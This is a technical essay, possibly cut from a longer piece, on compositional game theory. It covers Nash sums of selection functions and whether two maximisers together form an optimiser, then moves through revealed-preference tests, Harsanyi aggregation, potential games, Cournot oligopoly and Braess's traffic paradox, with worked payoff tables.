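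For the other direction, suppose that one small change to player 1's problem would make x acceptable, and another to player 2's problem would make y acceptable. The proof has to put both changes into a single game, which is possible because they affect different payoffs. Player 1's check uses only player 1's payoffs in column y, and player 2's uses only player 2's payoffs in row x. For games in which players move in turn, Ghani proves only the first direction.

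The proof depends on giving each player its own payoff. Suppose instead that there is one number, which player 1 wants to be high and player 2 wants to be low. It is 0 at the current profile. Player 1 could raise it to 2 by switching, and player 2 could lower it to −2. Changes of at most 1 can remove either player's reason to switch, but not both at once. Player 1 has no reason to switch if the 0 is raised to 1 and the 2 is lowered to 1. Player 2 has no reason to switch if the 0 is lowered to −1 and the −2 is raised to −1. No single game can include both changes, because the number at the current profile would have to be both 1 and −1.

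Ghani also defines a distance between selection functions. Roughly, two are within s of each other if each accepts only options that the other accepts to within s. Replacing each player in a pair with one within s of it gives a new pair within s of the old one, so the two errors do not accumulate.

However, two pairs that are close in this sense can still choose differently. A maximiser with a slack of 1 is within ½ of an exact maximiser, so a pair of them is within ½ of an exact pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the pair with slack accepts (C, C). The distance measures how much the payoffs would have to change to explain the difference. Here, it would be enough to raise the payoffs from cooperating by ½ and lower those from defecting by ½.

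### Open games

Later work included the Nash sum in a more general method for building games from smaller pieces. *Compositional game theory* (2016) introduced open games, which are parts of games that can be connected to other parts. An open game can receive information about earlier moves, pass its own moves on, and send payoffs back. Two open games can be placed side by side, so that their players move at the same time, or end to end, so that one follows the other.

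In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) separated decisions from the agents making them, which the original open games did not do. In their version, one part of the model describes how choices lead to rewards, and another describes the agents by their selection functions. They combine the agents using the Nash product, their generalisation of Hedges's operation, and check that it is associative and commutative in this wider setting. The setting can include joint behaviour that does not come from separate choices, such as two players following the same coin toss. They exclude this from the equilibria because the players are supposed to choose without communicating.

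In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with one choice each behave differently from one agent with two choices, even though the rules and payoffs are the same. When two agents each maximise their own payoff, the solution is (D, D). When one agent makes both choices and maximises the total payoff, the solution is (C, C).

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general version of this point and calls selection functions "highly non-compositional". In one of its games, two of the three players always receive the same payoff. The game has an equilibrium in which those two would do better if both switched, but neither gains by switching alone. A single player making both decisions would switch both at once, so the outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

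This is consistent with the Nash sum being associative. Players can be added together in any order, as long as they remain separate. Merging two players into one requires a new selection function, which their old ones do not determine. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the merged player could maximise the total payoff or player 1's payoff alone.

### Whether the result is trivial

The proof that a pair of optimisers is an optimiser does not require either player to choose well. It also works for two players who each minimise their own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gives a player a lower payoff than defecting, so these players both cooperate and get 2 each, which is more than two maximisers get. The proof also covers two players who cooperate in every game without considering the payoffs, and who together form an optimiser that always returns (C, C).

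The conclusion gives little information about the pair, as a count shows. Suppose each player has two options and there are two possible outcomes. A player can then face four decision problems and can respond to each with any of four sets of options, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible selection functions. With two players, there are at most 256² = 65,536 Nash sums. The pair can face 16 games and can respond to each with any of 16 sets of profiles, so there are 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, selection functions over profiles. At most one in 281 trillion of these is a Nash sum.

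A more informative theorem would describe what makes Nash sums different from other selection functions. One difference is that the pair accepts or rejects (x, y) regardless of what would happen if both players switched. This follows from the formula. In the prisoner's dilemma, the checks on (D, D) use the payoffs at (C, D), (D, C) and (D, D), but not at (C, C). Raising the payoffs from mutual cooperation to a million each would make (C, C) an equilibrium too, but the pair would still accept (D, D).

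Nardo replies to the charge of triviality that, under the broad definition, theorems about several agents reduce to theorems about one. The reduction is useful in practice, as Hedges's program shows, and it shortens proofs. For example, Ghani's approximation result is stated for two players, but a pair has its own selection function, so the result also applies to the pair and a third player, and then to any finite number.

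But only theorems that hold for every selection function transfer automatically. Those theorems must also hold for argmin and the printed card, so we can learn little from them about choosing well. A theorem about maximisers applies to the pair only if the pair is a maximiser, which it usually is not.

Closure also does not single out the broad definition. Suppose "optimiser" meant any maximiser or any group of maximisers. Combining two of these gives a larger group of maximisers, so this definition is closed too, yet it excludes both argmin and the printed card. Printed cards also form a closed class, since two cards together make the same choice in every game. Closure is therefore a reason to reject definitions that lack it, such as having a single utility function, but not a reason to prefer the broadest definition that has it.

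The reply therefore shows little more than convenience. The result itself does have some content, because it relies on the assumption, which can be false, that each player's acceptable options depend only on the outcomes that player could bring about by switching alone. If this holds for both players, the profiles that the pair accepts depend only on the game. A player who cooperates only with an exact copy of itself violates the assumption, because its acceptable options depend on who the other player is.

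### Whether maximisers already cover these cases

A reader of *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, the previous post in Nardo's series, doubted that the broad definition was needed. The reader argued that maximisers with suitable utility functions already show most of the behaviour the definition is supposed to add, especially if they can have limited information.

This is true of some of the examples. A satisficer that wants a payoff of at least 4 acts like a maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to payoffs of 4 or more and 0 to the rest. They differ only when every payoff is below 4, because the satisficer then accepts none of the options and the maximiser accepts them all. The voter who wants to have voted for the winner is also a maximiser, if the outcome includes their vote.

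The satisficer anchored at C is different. No utility function reproduces its choices, even one that depends on both the option and the payoff. To see why, suppose that the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, and write U(C, 0) for the utility of cooperating and getting 0. The satisficer accepts both options whenever D pays at least as much as C, so a maximiser with the same choices would have to be indifferent in three cases:

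- Both options pay 0, so U(C, 0) = U(D, 0).
- Both options pay 1, so U(C, 1) = U(D, 1).
- C pays 0 and D pays 1, so U(C, 0) = U(D, 1).

Together these make all four utilities equal. But when C yields 1 and D yields 0, the satisficer accepts only C, which requires U(C, 1) to be greater than U(D, 0).

A maximiser who is indifferent between everything might make every choice the satisficer makes, but it might also defect when cooperating pays more, which the satisficer never does. Describing the satisficer as indifferent therefore loses the only prediction we can make from its rule.

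Nardo looks beyond maximisers because many AI safety researchers worry about systems that maximise utility and so study systems that do not. Researchers can use the Nash sum to work out what might happen when a non-maximiser meets a maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the satisficer anchored at C may cooperate while the maximiser defects.

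## What the combined decision-maker loses

A maximiser with finitely many options and numerical payoffs always selects at least one option. It treats options with the same payoff alike, uses one ranking of payoffs in every problem, and chooses consistently across different menus. The Nash sum of two such maximisers can lack all four properties. In *Towards compositional game theory*, Hedges (2016) gives as a reason for not building game theory on maximisation that combining two perfect maximisers typically produces a system that does not perfectly maximise.

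### Always having an answer

Argmax is total, but matching pennies shows that the sum of two argmaxes is not. Nardo concludes in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* that for every combination of optimisers to be an optimiser, we must let optimisers return the empty set.

Mixed strategies restore an answer in finite games. Besides the proof based on Brouwer's theorem, Nash gave one that uses a fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, and it shows what each assumption contributes. Take any profile of mixed strategies and collect all the profiles in which every player best-responds to it. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists under three conditions:

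- The set of all profiles is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members.
- Each profile's collection of best responses is nonempty, closed and convex.
- If a sequence of profiles converges, and a sequence of best responses to them converges too, then the second limit is a best response to the first.

Pure strategies fail the first condition, because there is nothing halfway between heads and tails. Mixed strategies satisfy it if each player has finitely many pure strategies. With infinitely many, an equilibrium may not exist even with mixing. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever mixed strategy one player uses, the other can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with certainty, which is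 impossible.

Convex options are not enough either. Suppose each player picks a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 wants to be as far from player 2's number as possible, and player 2 wants to be as close to player 1's as possible. Player 2's best response is always to match player 1, who would then rather move away, so there is no equilibrium. The second condition fails because, if player 2 picks ½, player 1's best responses are 0 and 1 but nothing in between. Mixed strategies in a finite game avoid this problem because players compare expected payoffs, so any blend of two equally good mixtures is just as good.

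Hedges's *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* extends the theorem to players who are not maximisers. The number of players and each player's set of pure options must still be finite, and it must be possible to average outcomes. Each player's quantifier must be total, and the set of outcomes it returns must be closed and convex. The quantifier must also satisfy a version of the third condition above, so that an outcome that is acceptable for every problem in a converging sequence is also acceptable at the limit. There must always be a pure option that leads to an acceptable outcome. A mixed equilibrium then exists, although the proof gives no method for finding it.

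Hedges and colleagues describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine, a rule that fails these conditions. Suppose the wines cost 30, 29.99 and 20. The diner orders the one at 29.99 and keeps choosing it as its price rises towards 30, but when it reaches 30, the second-highest price on the menu drops to 20. A diner who counts tied wines separately does not have this problem, because the second wine in the list 30, 30, 20 still costs 30. The theorem covers this version of the rule.

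However, under the theorem, a mixture is acceptable if its expected outcome is acceptable, which may not suit such a player. If the wines cost 30, 20 and 10, the diner would accept a coin toss between the most expensive and the cheapest because the expected price is 20, even though the diner would never order either. A maximiser does not have this problem, because a mixture reaches the highest expected payoff only if every option in it does. According to Hedges, nobody knows a general way to define mixed equilibria for players with arbitrary selection functions.

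Even for maximisers, mixing gives the pair fewer options than it would give a single agent controlling both coins. A single agent could show (H, H) half the time and (T, T) half the time, but two players who randomise independently cannot. If each shows heads half the time, the coins match only half the time. Two numbers, each player's chance of heads, determine an independent mixture over the four profiles, whereas an arbitrary mixture requires three. The pair could produce the missing mixtures with a shared signal, which is the idea behind correlated equilibrium.

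Hedges had hoped to prove a version of Nash's theorem that would hold for any way of connecting games, but found a counterexample. Player 1 chooses two coins, possibly with correlated randomness. Player 2 sees the second coin, then shows one of their own and wins if it differs from player 1's first coin. The definition of equilibrium in this framework requires player 2's rule to be a best response to every distribution player 1 might have used, including those player 1 did not use. After seeing heads, player 2 would need a response that is best whether the first coin is heads or tails. No such response exists, so there is no equilibrium. Hedges treats this as a fault in the definition, since it requires far more of player 2 than Nash's does.

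### Judging options by their outcomes

Argmax is closed: if it accepts one option, it accepts every other option with the same outcome. Nardo uses a story about two children to show that a pair of maximisers can lack this property. Angelica and Tommy have one cookie each. If only Angelica is awake, she takes both cookies. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble. If both or neither are awake, each keeps one cookie. Angelica picks the row of the payoff matrix.

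| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| **Angelica awake** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Angelica asleep** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both children are awake, neither gains by going to sleep, because Angelica would be in trouble and Tommy would lose his cookie. When both are asleep, Angelica gains by waking up. When only Angelica is awake, Tommy would rather be awake too, and when only Tommy is awake, each child would rather switch, so neither of these profiles is an equilibrium. The pair therefore accepts being awake together and rejects being asleep together, even though each child gets exactly one cookie in both cases.

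Nardo tentatively suggests that this might be one way for a group to follow rules even though its members care only about consequences. The comparison is loose, because the pair has no rule against sleeping. If Angelica got only 1 from being the only one awake, she would have no reason to wake up, and both sleeping would also be an equilibrium. The pair rejects an outcome only if one member could gain by changing her own choice, whereas a rule against sleeping would apply even if there were no cookies to steal.

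This failure is also relevant to whether profiles should be tested by the players' options or by outcomes. *Higher-Order Game Theory* calls a profile a selection equilibrium if it passes the test on options, and a quantifier equilibrium if it passes the test on outcomes.

The two tests already disagreed in the earlier vote, where the voters only wanted to have backed the winner. Hedges and co-authors call such voters Keynesian, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to backing whichever contestant other people will back. The tests still disagree if judge 1 wants A to win and only judges 2 and 3 are Keynesian. The profile (A, B, A) is then a quantifier equilibrium, because A wins whatever judge 2 does and the other two judges are satisfied. But judge 2 voted for the loser, so the profile is not a selection equilibrium.

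The table below gives the number of profiles, out of eight, that each test accepts with different judges.

| Judges | Quantifier equilibria | Selection equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| One wants A to win, two want to back the winner | 6 | 4 |
| All three want to back the winner | 8 | 2 |
| All three want to back the loser | 8 | 6 |

In the second and third rows, everything passes the test on outcomes, so that test predicts nothing. Only the two unanimous votes pass the test on options in one row, and only the six split votes pass it in the other.

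The two tests agree when every player's selection function is closed, meaning that the player treats options with the same outcome alike. If the actual outcome passes a player's test on outcomes, then some acceptable option leads to that outcome. The player's actual option leads to it too, so the actual option is also acceptable. Maximisers are closed, so ordinary game theory doesn't need two definitions.

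Angelica and Tommy are both maximisers, so either test, applied to each child, accepts only the profile in which both are awake. But the combination of the two is not closed, and the tests give different results when the pair is treated as one player. The only acceptable profile gives each child one cookie. A quantifier for the pair would record only that outcome, and recovering the pair's choices from it would wrongly add the profile in which both are asleep, which has the same outcome. A theory that describes individuals by their acceptable outcomes can therefore work for individual maximisers and still give the wrong answer about a pair of them.

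One repair is to count the profile as part of the outcome. "One cookie each, both awake" and "one cookie each, both asleep" are then different outcomes, so the pair no longer treats two ways of reaching the same outcome differently. This also works for the Keynesian judges, if the outcome includes their votes. But the repair makes the property trivial, because if every option has its own outcome, every selection function is closed, including one that always chooses the same option. Nardo makes a related point about moral philosophy, where people sometimes say that every theory is consequentialist because an act is one of its own consequences.

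### One ranking for every game

A maximiser treats equal payoffs alike and ranks unequal ones the same way in every problem. A pair of maximisers cannot rank payoff pairs this consistently, as two games prove. As before, the prisoner's dilemma requires a ranking that puts (1, 1) above (2, 2). But in Hi-Lo, (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, so (2, 2) and (1, 1) must rank equally.

The proof shows that no ranking can do both, however it weighs one player's payoff against the other's.

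The claim fails even if the pair has a ranking that it uses to pick one equilibrium when a game has several, as Hi-Lo does. The prisoner's dilemma would then force the pair to choose (B, B) in Hi-Lo, which is already an unattractive result. The counterexample is a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs of the two profiles where the players choose differently are swapped, so that a lone cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 0.

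| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (C, C). The pair chooses (2, 2) over (1, 1) here, but (1, 1) over (2, 2) in the original game. Each game has only one equilibrium, so there are no ties to break.

The two games offer the same four pairs of payoffs. A maximiser would accept the same outcomes in both, a property that Hedges and colleagues call context-independence. The combined decision-maker lacks this property, because rearranging the four outcomes changes which one it accepts. So no rule for choosing from a set of payoff pairs can describe its choices, even a rule that doesn't use a ranking.

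Counting the profile as part of the outcome does not help this time. In both games, (C, C) gives payoffs of 2, 2 and (D, D) gives 1, 1, so each outcome stays the same across the games even under the fuller description. The pair still chooses (C, C) over (D, D) in one game and does the reverse in the other. To remove the conflict, the description would have to include what each player could have got by switching. The outcome would then contain much of the game itself, and we could learn little from a ranking of such outcomes about what the pair is trying to achieve.

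The equilibria of one particular game can still maximise some function on its profiles. A potential function, where one exists, is such a function, and it is closely connected to the players' incentives. But the pair lacks a ranking of outcomes that stays the same when the game changes.

### Consistent choices from different menus

Economists use several conditions to judge whether a person's choices from different menus are consistent. The equilibria of a game satisfy one of them, because an equilibrium remains an equilibrium when other options are removed.

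A preference maximiser must also avoid cycles, and the pair in matching pennies does not. Remove one option from one player, so that only the other player has a choice. There are four ways to do this:

- If player 1 must show heads, player 2 shows tails, so the pair chooses (H, T) over (H, H).
- If player 2 must show tails, player 1 shows tails, so the pair chooses (T, T) over (H, T).
- If player 1 must show tails, player 2 shows heads, so the pair chooses (T, H) over (T, T).
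- If player 2 must show heads, player 1 shows heads, so the pair chooses (H, H) over (T, H).

The choices form the same cycle that the players follow when they take turns. Each choice is sensible for the player who makes it, but no single ranking of the profiles fits all four choices. This also explains why the full game has no equilibrium. An equilibrium of the full game would have to be accepted in both of the smaller games that contain it, but every profile is rejected in one of them.

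The pair can be inconsistent even in games that have an equilibrium. One example is Hi-Lo with a third option, E, for player 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **E** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

(A, A) is still an equilibrium, since E would give player 1 nothing against A. (B, B) no longer is, because player 1 could switch to E and get 2 instead of 1. No profile containing E is an equilibrium either, since player 2 would switch to A at (E, B) and player 1 would switch to A at (E, A).

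The new option therefore changes what the pair accepts, even though the pair never accepts the new option. In the original game the pair accepts both (A, A) and (B, B). A preference maximiser that made the same choices would have to rank the two equally, and so accept both or neither whenever both were available. In the larger game the pair accepts only (A, A).

Player 1 is still acting rationally, but now has a better reply to B than before. Neither player can switch between (A, A) and (B, B) alone, so neither compares the two, and the pair's acceptance of (B, B) does not reflect such a comparison.

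### What choices alone can reveal

Equilibrium play rules out some behaviour, even though the pair's choices break the usual tests of consistency. Yves Sprumont showed this in *On the Testable Implications of Collective Choice Theories* (2000). Sprumont imagines an observer who sees which profiles a group chooses but doesn't know its members' preferences. The observer can remove options from any of the players and see what the group chooses from the rest. Sprumont asks when some set of preferences, one for each player, would make the group's choices exactly the Nash equilibria in every case.

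The answer comes down to three requirements:

- When only one player has a choice, that player's choices are consistent in the ordinary sense.
- A profile that the group chooses in a large game is still chosen in any smaller game that contains it.
- A profile that the group chooses in two games is also chosen in the game that merges them, where each player has its options from both.

The second and third requirements are close to the conditions that Crescenzi later used for games with known payoffs. The proof that the three are enough starts by working out each player's preferences from the one-player choices, for every fixed choice by the others. If the group chooses a profile, then by the second requirement it would still choose that profile if only one player were free to move, so every player's option is a best response. Conversely, if every player's option in a profile is a best response,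 the group chooses that profile in each of the one-player games that contain it. Merging those games gives back the full game, so by the third requirement the group chooses the profile there as well.

These requirements rule out some plausible behaviour. Suppose two people always choose (C, C) in the prisoner's dilemma, but when player 1 can only choose C, player 2 always chooses D. This violates the second requirement, so no preferences over profiles can make these choices equilibria. Yet people might behave this way if, for instance, they had made a promise to cooperate that applies only when both are free to choose.

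The third requirement can also distinguish a pair from a single agent. Suppose one agent controls both moves in Hi-Lo and maximises the total payoff. If either move is fixed at B, the agent picks B for the other, since a total of 2 is better than 0. Merging the two cases gives the full game, where the agent chooses (A, A) instead of (B, B). Two separate players would still accept (B, B). In this respect the pair is more consistent than the maximiser, although (B, B) pays them less than (A, A).

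Sprumont's observer needs to see choices from a great many menus, which real data rarely include. With only a few observations, almost any choices can be equilibria for suitable preferences, so a practical test has to assume more about the players' payoffs.

*Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2013) does this for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. In the Cournot model, firms choose their quantities simultaneously and the market price depends on the total. A Cournot equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of this game. The test uses the market price and each firm's output at several dates. It allows demand to change between dates in any way, as long as a larger total always means a lower price. It assumes that each firm's costs stay the same and that marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, does not fall as output rises.

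Under these assumptions, a firm that sells one more unit gains its margin (the price minus its marginal cost) but lowers the price of everything else it sells. At an equilibrium the two effects balance. An extra unit from any firm lowers the price by the same amount, so each firm's margin must be proportional to its output, which an observer can check.

Suppose the price is 12 and two firms produce 30 and 60 units. The larger firm's margin is at most 12, because its marginal cost cannot be negative. The smaller firm's margin is half as large, so it is at most 6, and its marginal cost is at least 6. Later the price is 5 and the firms produce 35 and 65. The smaller firm is producing more than before, so its marginal cost must still be at least 6. It would lose money on its last unit and could do better by producing less. Therefore, no combination of cost functions and demand curves makes both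 observations Cournot equilibria.

Carvajal and colleagues turned this reasoning into a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly, and applied it to monthly data on crude oil, treating oil-producing countries as the firms. Because costs change over the years, they split the data into short periods and tested each one separately. The test rejected Cournot behaviour in many of these periods, and rejected it more often when they lengthened the periods or included more countries. Some increase was inevitable, because extra data can only add to the conditions that costs have to satisfy.

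The result shows that ordinary market data can refute the claim that players' joint behaviour is an equilibrium. It is weaker evidence about what oil producers were doing. A rejection could mean that countries were coordinating their output, that their costs had changed within a few months, or that they could not adjust production quickly enough to reach a best response. A rejection counts against Cournot's model and the cost assumptions together, so other games between the same countries might still fit.

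### When a group maximises a weighted sum

There are conditions under which a group does behave like a single maximiser. The best-known result of this kind comes from John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose each member of a group has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each has a utility function and maximises its expected value. Harsanyi's theorem makes two demands of the group:

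- The group's own preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference, after Vilfredo Pareto.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant. For two members this means

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c.

The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which implies that the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the two members' expected utilities from it. If a coin, fair or biased, decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities from the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Because the group also satisfies the axioms, its utility is the average of its own two utilities, with the same weights. The function that turns members' utilities into the group's utility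 therefore preserves weighted averages, and only functions of the form above do so.

Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights, since even a group that always wanted its members to do badly would satisfy it. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stronger condition, that the group prefers one lottery to another if no member likes the first less and at least one likes it more.

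A group may have good reason not to maximise a weighted sum, as the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967. Suppose the group has one indivisible prize and two members with equal claims to it. A weighted sum that treats them equally gives the same value to handing the prize to member 1, handing it to member 2 and tossing a coin. Diamond thought that a fair group would prefer the coin, since it gives both members a chance. This preference violates the independence axiom, but it respects everyone's interests.

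Under equilibrium play, the pair lacks consistent preferences, since no single ranking fits its choices across games. It also fails to respect preferences that its members share. Angelica and Tommy are each indifferent between both being awake and both being asleep, yet the pair accepts one and rejects the other, which violates Pareto indifference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair violates the stronger condition, because it chooses (D, D) over (C, C) even though both players prefer (C, C).

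In the prisoner's dilemma alone, weights of −1 for each player would make the equilibrium (D, D) the group's best outcome, since it has the lowest total payoff. In Hi-Lo, no weights make the equilibria, and only the equilibria, optimal. For (A, A) and (B, B) to tie for the highest value, 2w₁ + 2w₂ must equal w₁ + w₂, so w₁ + w₂ must be zero. Every profile then has a value of zero, and the group would also accept (A, B), which is not an equilibrium.

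The conflict with Pareto's condition arises because each player's best response depends only on its own payoff and ignores the effect on the other player. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player receives an extra 100 whenever the other one cooperates. Mutual cooperation now gives each player 102, and mutual defection still gives each 1. Defecting is still better by 1 for each player, whatever the other does, because a player's own choice doesn't affect whether it receives the bonus. (D, D) therefore remains the only equilibrium, although any sum of the payoffs with positive weights would favour (C, C) over (D, D) by a wide margin.

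## When the equilibrium maximises a single function

Each game may have its own function that its equilibria maximise, even though no single ranking of payoff pairs fits a pair of maximisers in every game. Economists often make this weaker kind of claim, as when they say that a competitive market maximises welfare given its buyers' tastes and its producers' costs.

The claim that an equilibrium maximises a single function is trivial if any function is allowed, because one can always choose a function that equals 1 at every equilibrium and 0 everywhere else. The function is informative about the players only if it is more closely connected to their payoffs.

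### Potential functions

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied one such connection in *Potential Games* (1996). An exact potential is a function P on profiles that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches options. With two players, this means that for all options

- P(a′, b) − P(a, b) = u₁(a′, b) − u₁(a, b), and
- P(a, b′) − P(a, b) = u₂(a, b′) − u₂(a, b).

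The prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential, which Wolitzky (2022), in *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games*, gives as follows.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 |

A player who switches from C to D always gains 1 and raises P by 1. P is the number of defectors, so the pair maximises it by choosing (D, D). Neither player wants to maximise P, since each would rather the other cooperated. The total payoff is 4 minus the number of defectors, so the profile with the highest potential has the lowest total payoff.

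Player 1's payoff is P plus an extra term that depends only on player 2's action, which is +2 if player 2 cooperates and −1 if player 2 defects. Player 1 can't affect that term, so it chooses as if its payoff were P, and the same goes for player 2. When player 1 switches to D, P rises by 1 but player 2's extra term falls by 3, so player 2 loses 2. Economists call a side effect like this an externality, and P leaves it out.

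In every game with an exact potential, each player's payoff is a shared function P, the potential, plus a part that depends only on what the others do. A strategy profile that maximises P is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching would also raise P. P has a maximum in any finite game, so every finite potential game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

The payoffs also determine the exact potential P up to an added constant. Any profile can be reached from any other by changing one player's option at a time, and each step changes P by the same amount as that player's payoff.

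Potentials can differ a great deal between games. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where a lone cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 0, switching from D to C always gains a player 2. The potential is then twice the number of cooperators, so it is highest at (C, C) instead of (D, D).

### Testing for a potential

Monderer and Shapley found a test that does not require guessing the function. In a four-step cycle, one player switches options, a second player switches, the first switches back, and then the second switches back. The game has an exact potential if and only if, in every such cycle, the players' gains from their own switches add up to zero.

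The table applies the test to two games, starting from (C, C) in the prisoner's dilemma and (H, H) in matching pennies.

| Step | Gain in the prisoner's dilemma | Gain in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 switches | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 switches | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 switches back | −1 | 2 |
| Player 1 switches back | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 8 |

If there is a potential P, the gains around a four-step cycle must total zero, because P ends the cycle at the value it started from. Conversely, if every four-step cycle totals zero, we can construct P by setting it to zero at any one profile and defining its value at each other profile as the sum of the gains from changing options one at a time to get there. The route doesn't affect the sum, because a series of four-step detours, each adding zero, can turn any route into any other.

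Matching pennies also fails the weaker condition of having an ordinal potential, a function that rises exactly when the player who switches gains, though not necessarily by the same amount. Four profitable switches in a row return the players to their original choices, so the function would have to rise four times and end at its starting value.

The weaker condition is useful because exact potentials depend on the units of the payoffs. In Hi-Lo, the shared payoff is itself an exact potential. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 leaves player 1's preferences unchanged, even over lotteries, but the switching players' gains around the four-step cycle no longer sum to zero, so the game no longer has an exact potential. The original shared payoff is still an ordinal potential, because it rises exactly when the player who switches gains.

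*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) splits a game into several simpler games that the players play at once, one for each set of "active" players, whose choices affect the payoffs. The original game has an exact potential if and only if, in each of these simpler games, all the active players have the same payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the simpler game in which both players are active has zero payoffs, and the dilemma has an exact potential. Matching pennies has no exact potential, because the simpler game with both players active is the entire game, and one player's payoffs are the negatives of the other's.

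Few games meet this condition. In a two-player game with two options each, the eight payoffs must satisfy one equation. With ten options each, the payoffs must satisfy 81 independent equations.

### What competing firms maximise

In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) notes that a monopolist maximises profit, and that a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare, even though each firm pursues its own profit. Slade asks whether a few firms that respond to each other also behave as if they were maximising something, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for their equilibria to look the same to an observer as the solution of a single optimisation problem.

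In Cournot's model, for example, suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂, and the price minus the cost of making a unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best output is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only if each firm produces 4. Each then makes 4 on every unit and earns 16, so together they earn 32. If each produced 3 instead, they would make 6 on every unit and earn 36 together, the most they can.

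The game has the exact potential

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

Subtracting firm 1's profit from P leaves 12q₂ − q₂², which firm 1 cannot affect, and the same holds for firm 2 with its own profit. P is 48 at the equilibrium and 45 when each firm produces 3. Joint profit equals P − q₁q₂. If firm 1 produces slightly more, the price falls on everything firm 2 sells, and the q₁q₂ term deducts this loss, which P leaves out.

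A fuller answer to Slade's question comes from adding more firms to the same market. Write Q for total output. Buyers gain Q²/2 from being able to buy at less than they would have been willing to pay, so welfare, counting both buyers and firms, is 12Q − Q²/2. With any number of firms, the potential works out as

P = welfare − ½(q₁² + q₂² + …).

| Number of firms | Output of each | Joint profit | Welfare | Potential |
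|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 54 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 48 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 71.5 | 66 |

For a single firm, the potential is its profit. As the number of firms grows, the gap between P and welfare shrinks towards zero. Although each firm maximises only its own profit, an oligopoly in this market therefore maximises something between a monopolist's profit and the welfare that a competitive market maximises.

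The exact potential requires demand to be a straight line. If both firms have the same constant cost per unit and both outputs are positive, q₁q₂ times the margin on each unit is an ordinal potential for other demand curves too. When q₂ is fixed, this function is firm 1's profit times the positive constant q₂, so it rises whenever firm 1's profit does. In the example, it is 64 at the equilibrium and 54 when each firm produces 3.

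This second function peaks at the same profile as P but ranks some other profiles differently. P is higher when the firms produce 6 and 1 than when they produce 2 each (41 against 36), but the second function is lower (30 against 32). So if a function only has to match the direction of each firm's gains, there is no single function that the firms are maximising.

This is useful in practice because an optimisation problem is usually easier to solve than a game. *The Fictitious Payoff Function* (Slade, 1989) extends the idea to a class of games that unfold over time. The market again acts as if it were maximising one function, so an equilibrium can be found by ordinary optimisation.

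### A new road that slows everyone down

An equilibrium can maximise something very different from what the players want. Dietrich Braess published an example in 1968, which appeared in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005).

In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, passing through either A or B. Only two of the four roads get congested.

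| Road | Minutes when T drivers use it |
|---|---|
| Start to A | T/100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | T/100 |

In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers go each way, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now suppose the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time. Even if everyone uses the road from Start to A, it takes only 40 minutes, so reaching B through A is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from Start to B. In the same way, it is always faster to finish the trip from B than from A. All 4,000 drivers therefore go from Start to A to B to End, which takes 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 85.

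Traffic games have a potential, which Wolitzky explains by imagining that drivers enter each road one after another. Each driver counts only the delay caused by the drivers who have entered so far, and the potential is the sum of these delays. When a driver joins a road, the potential rises by that driver's own travel time, but not by the time the other drivers on the road lose. Because drivers want short trips, the equilibrium minimises the potential.

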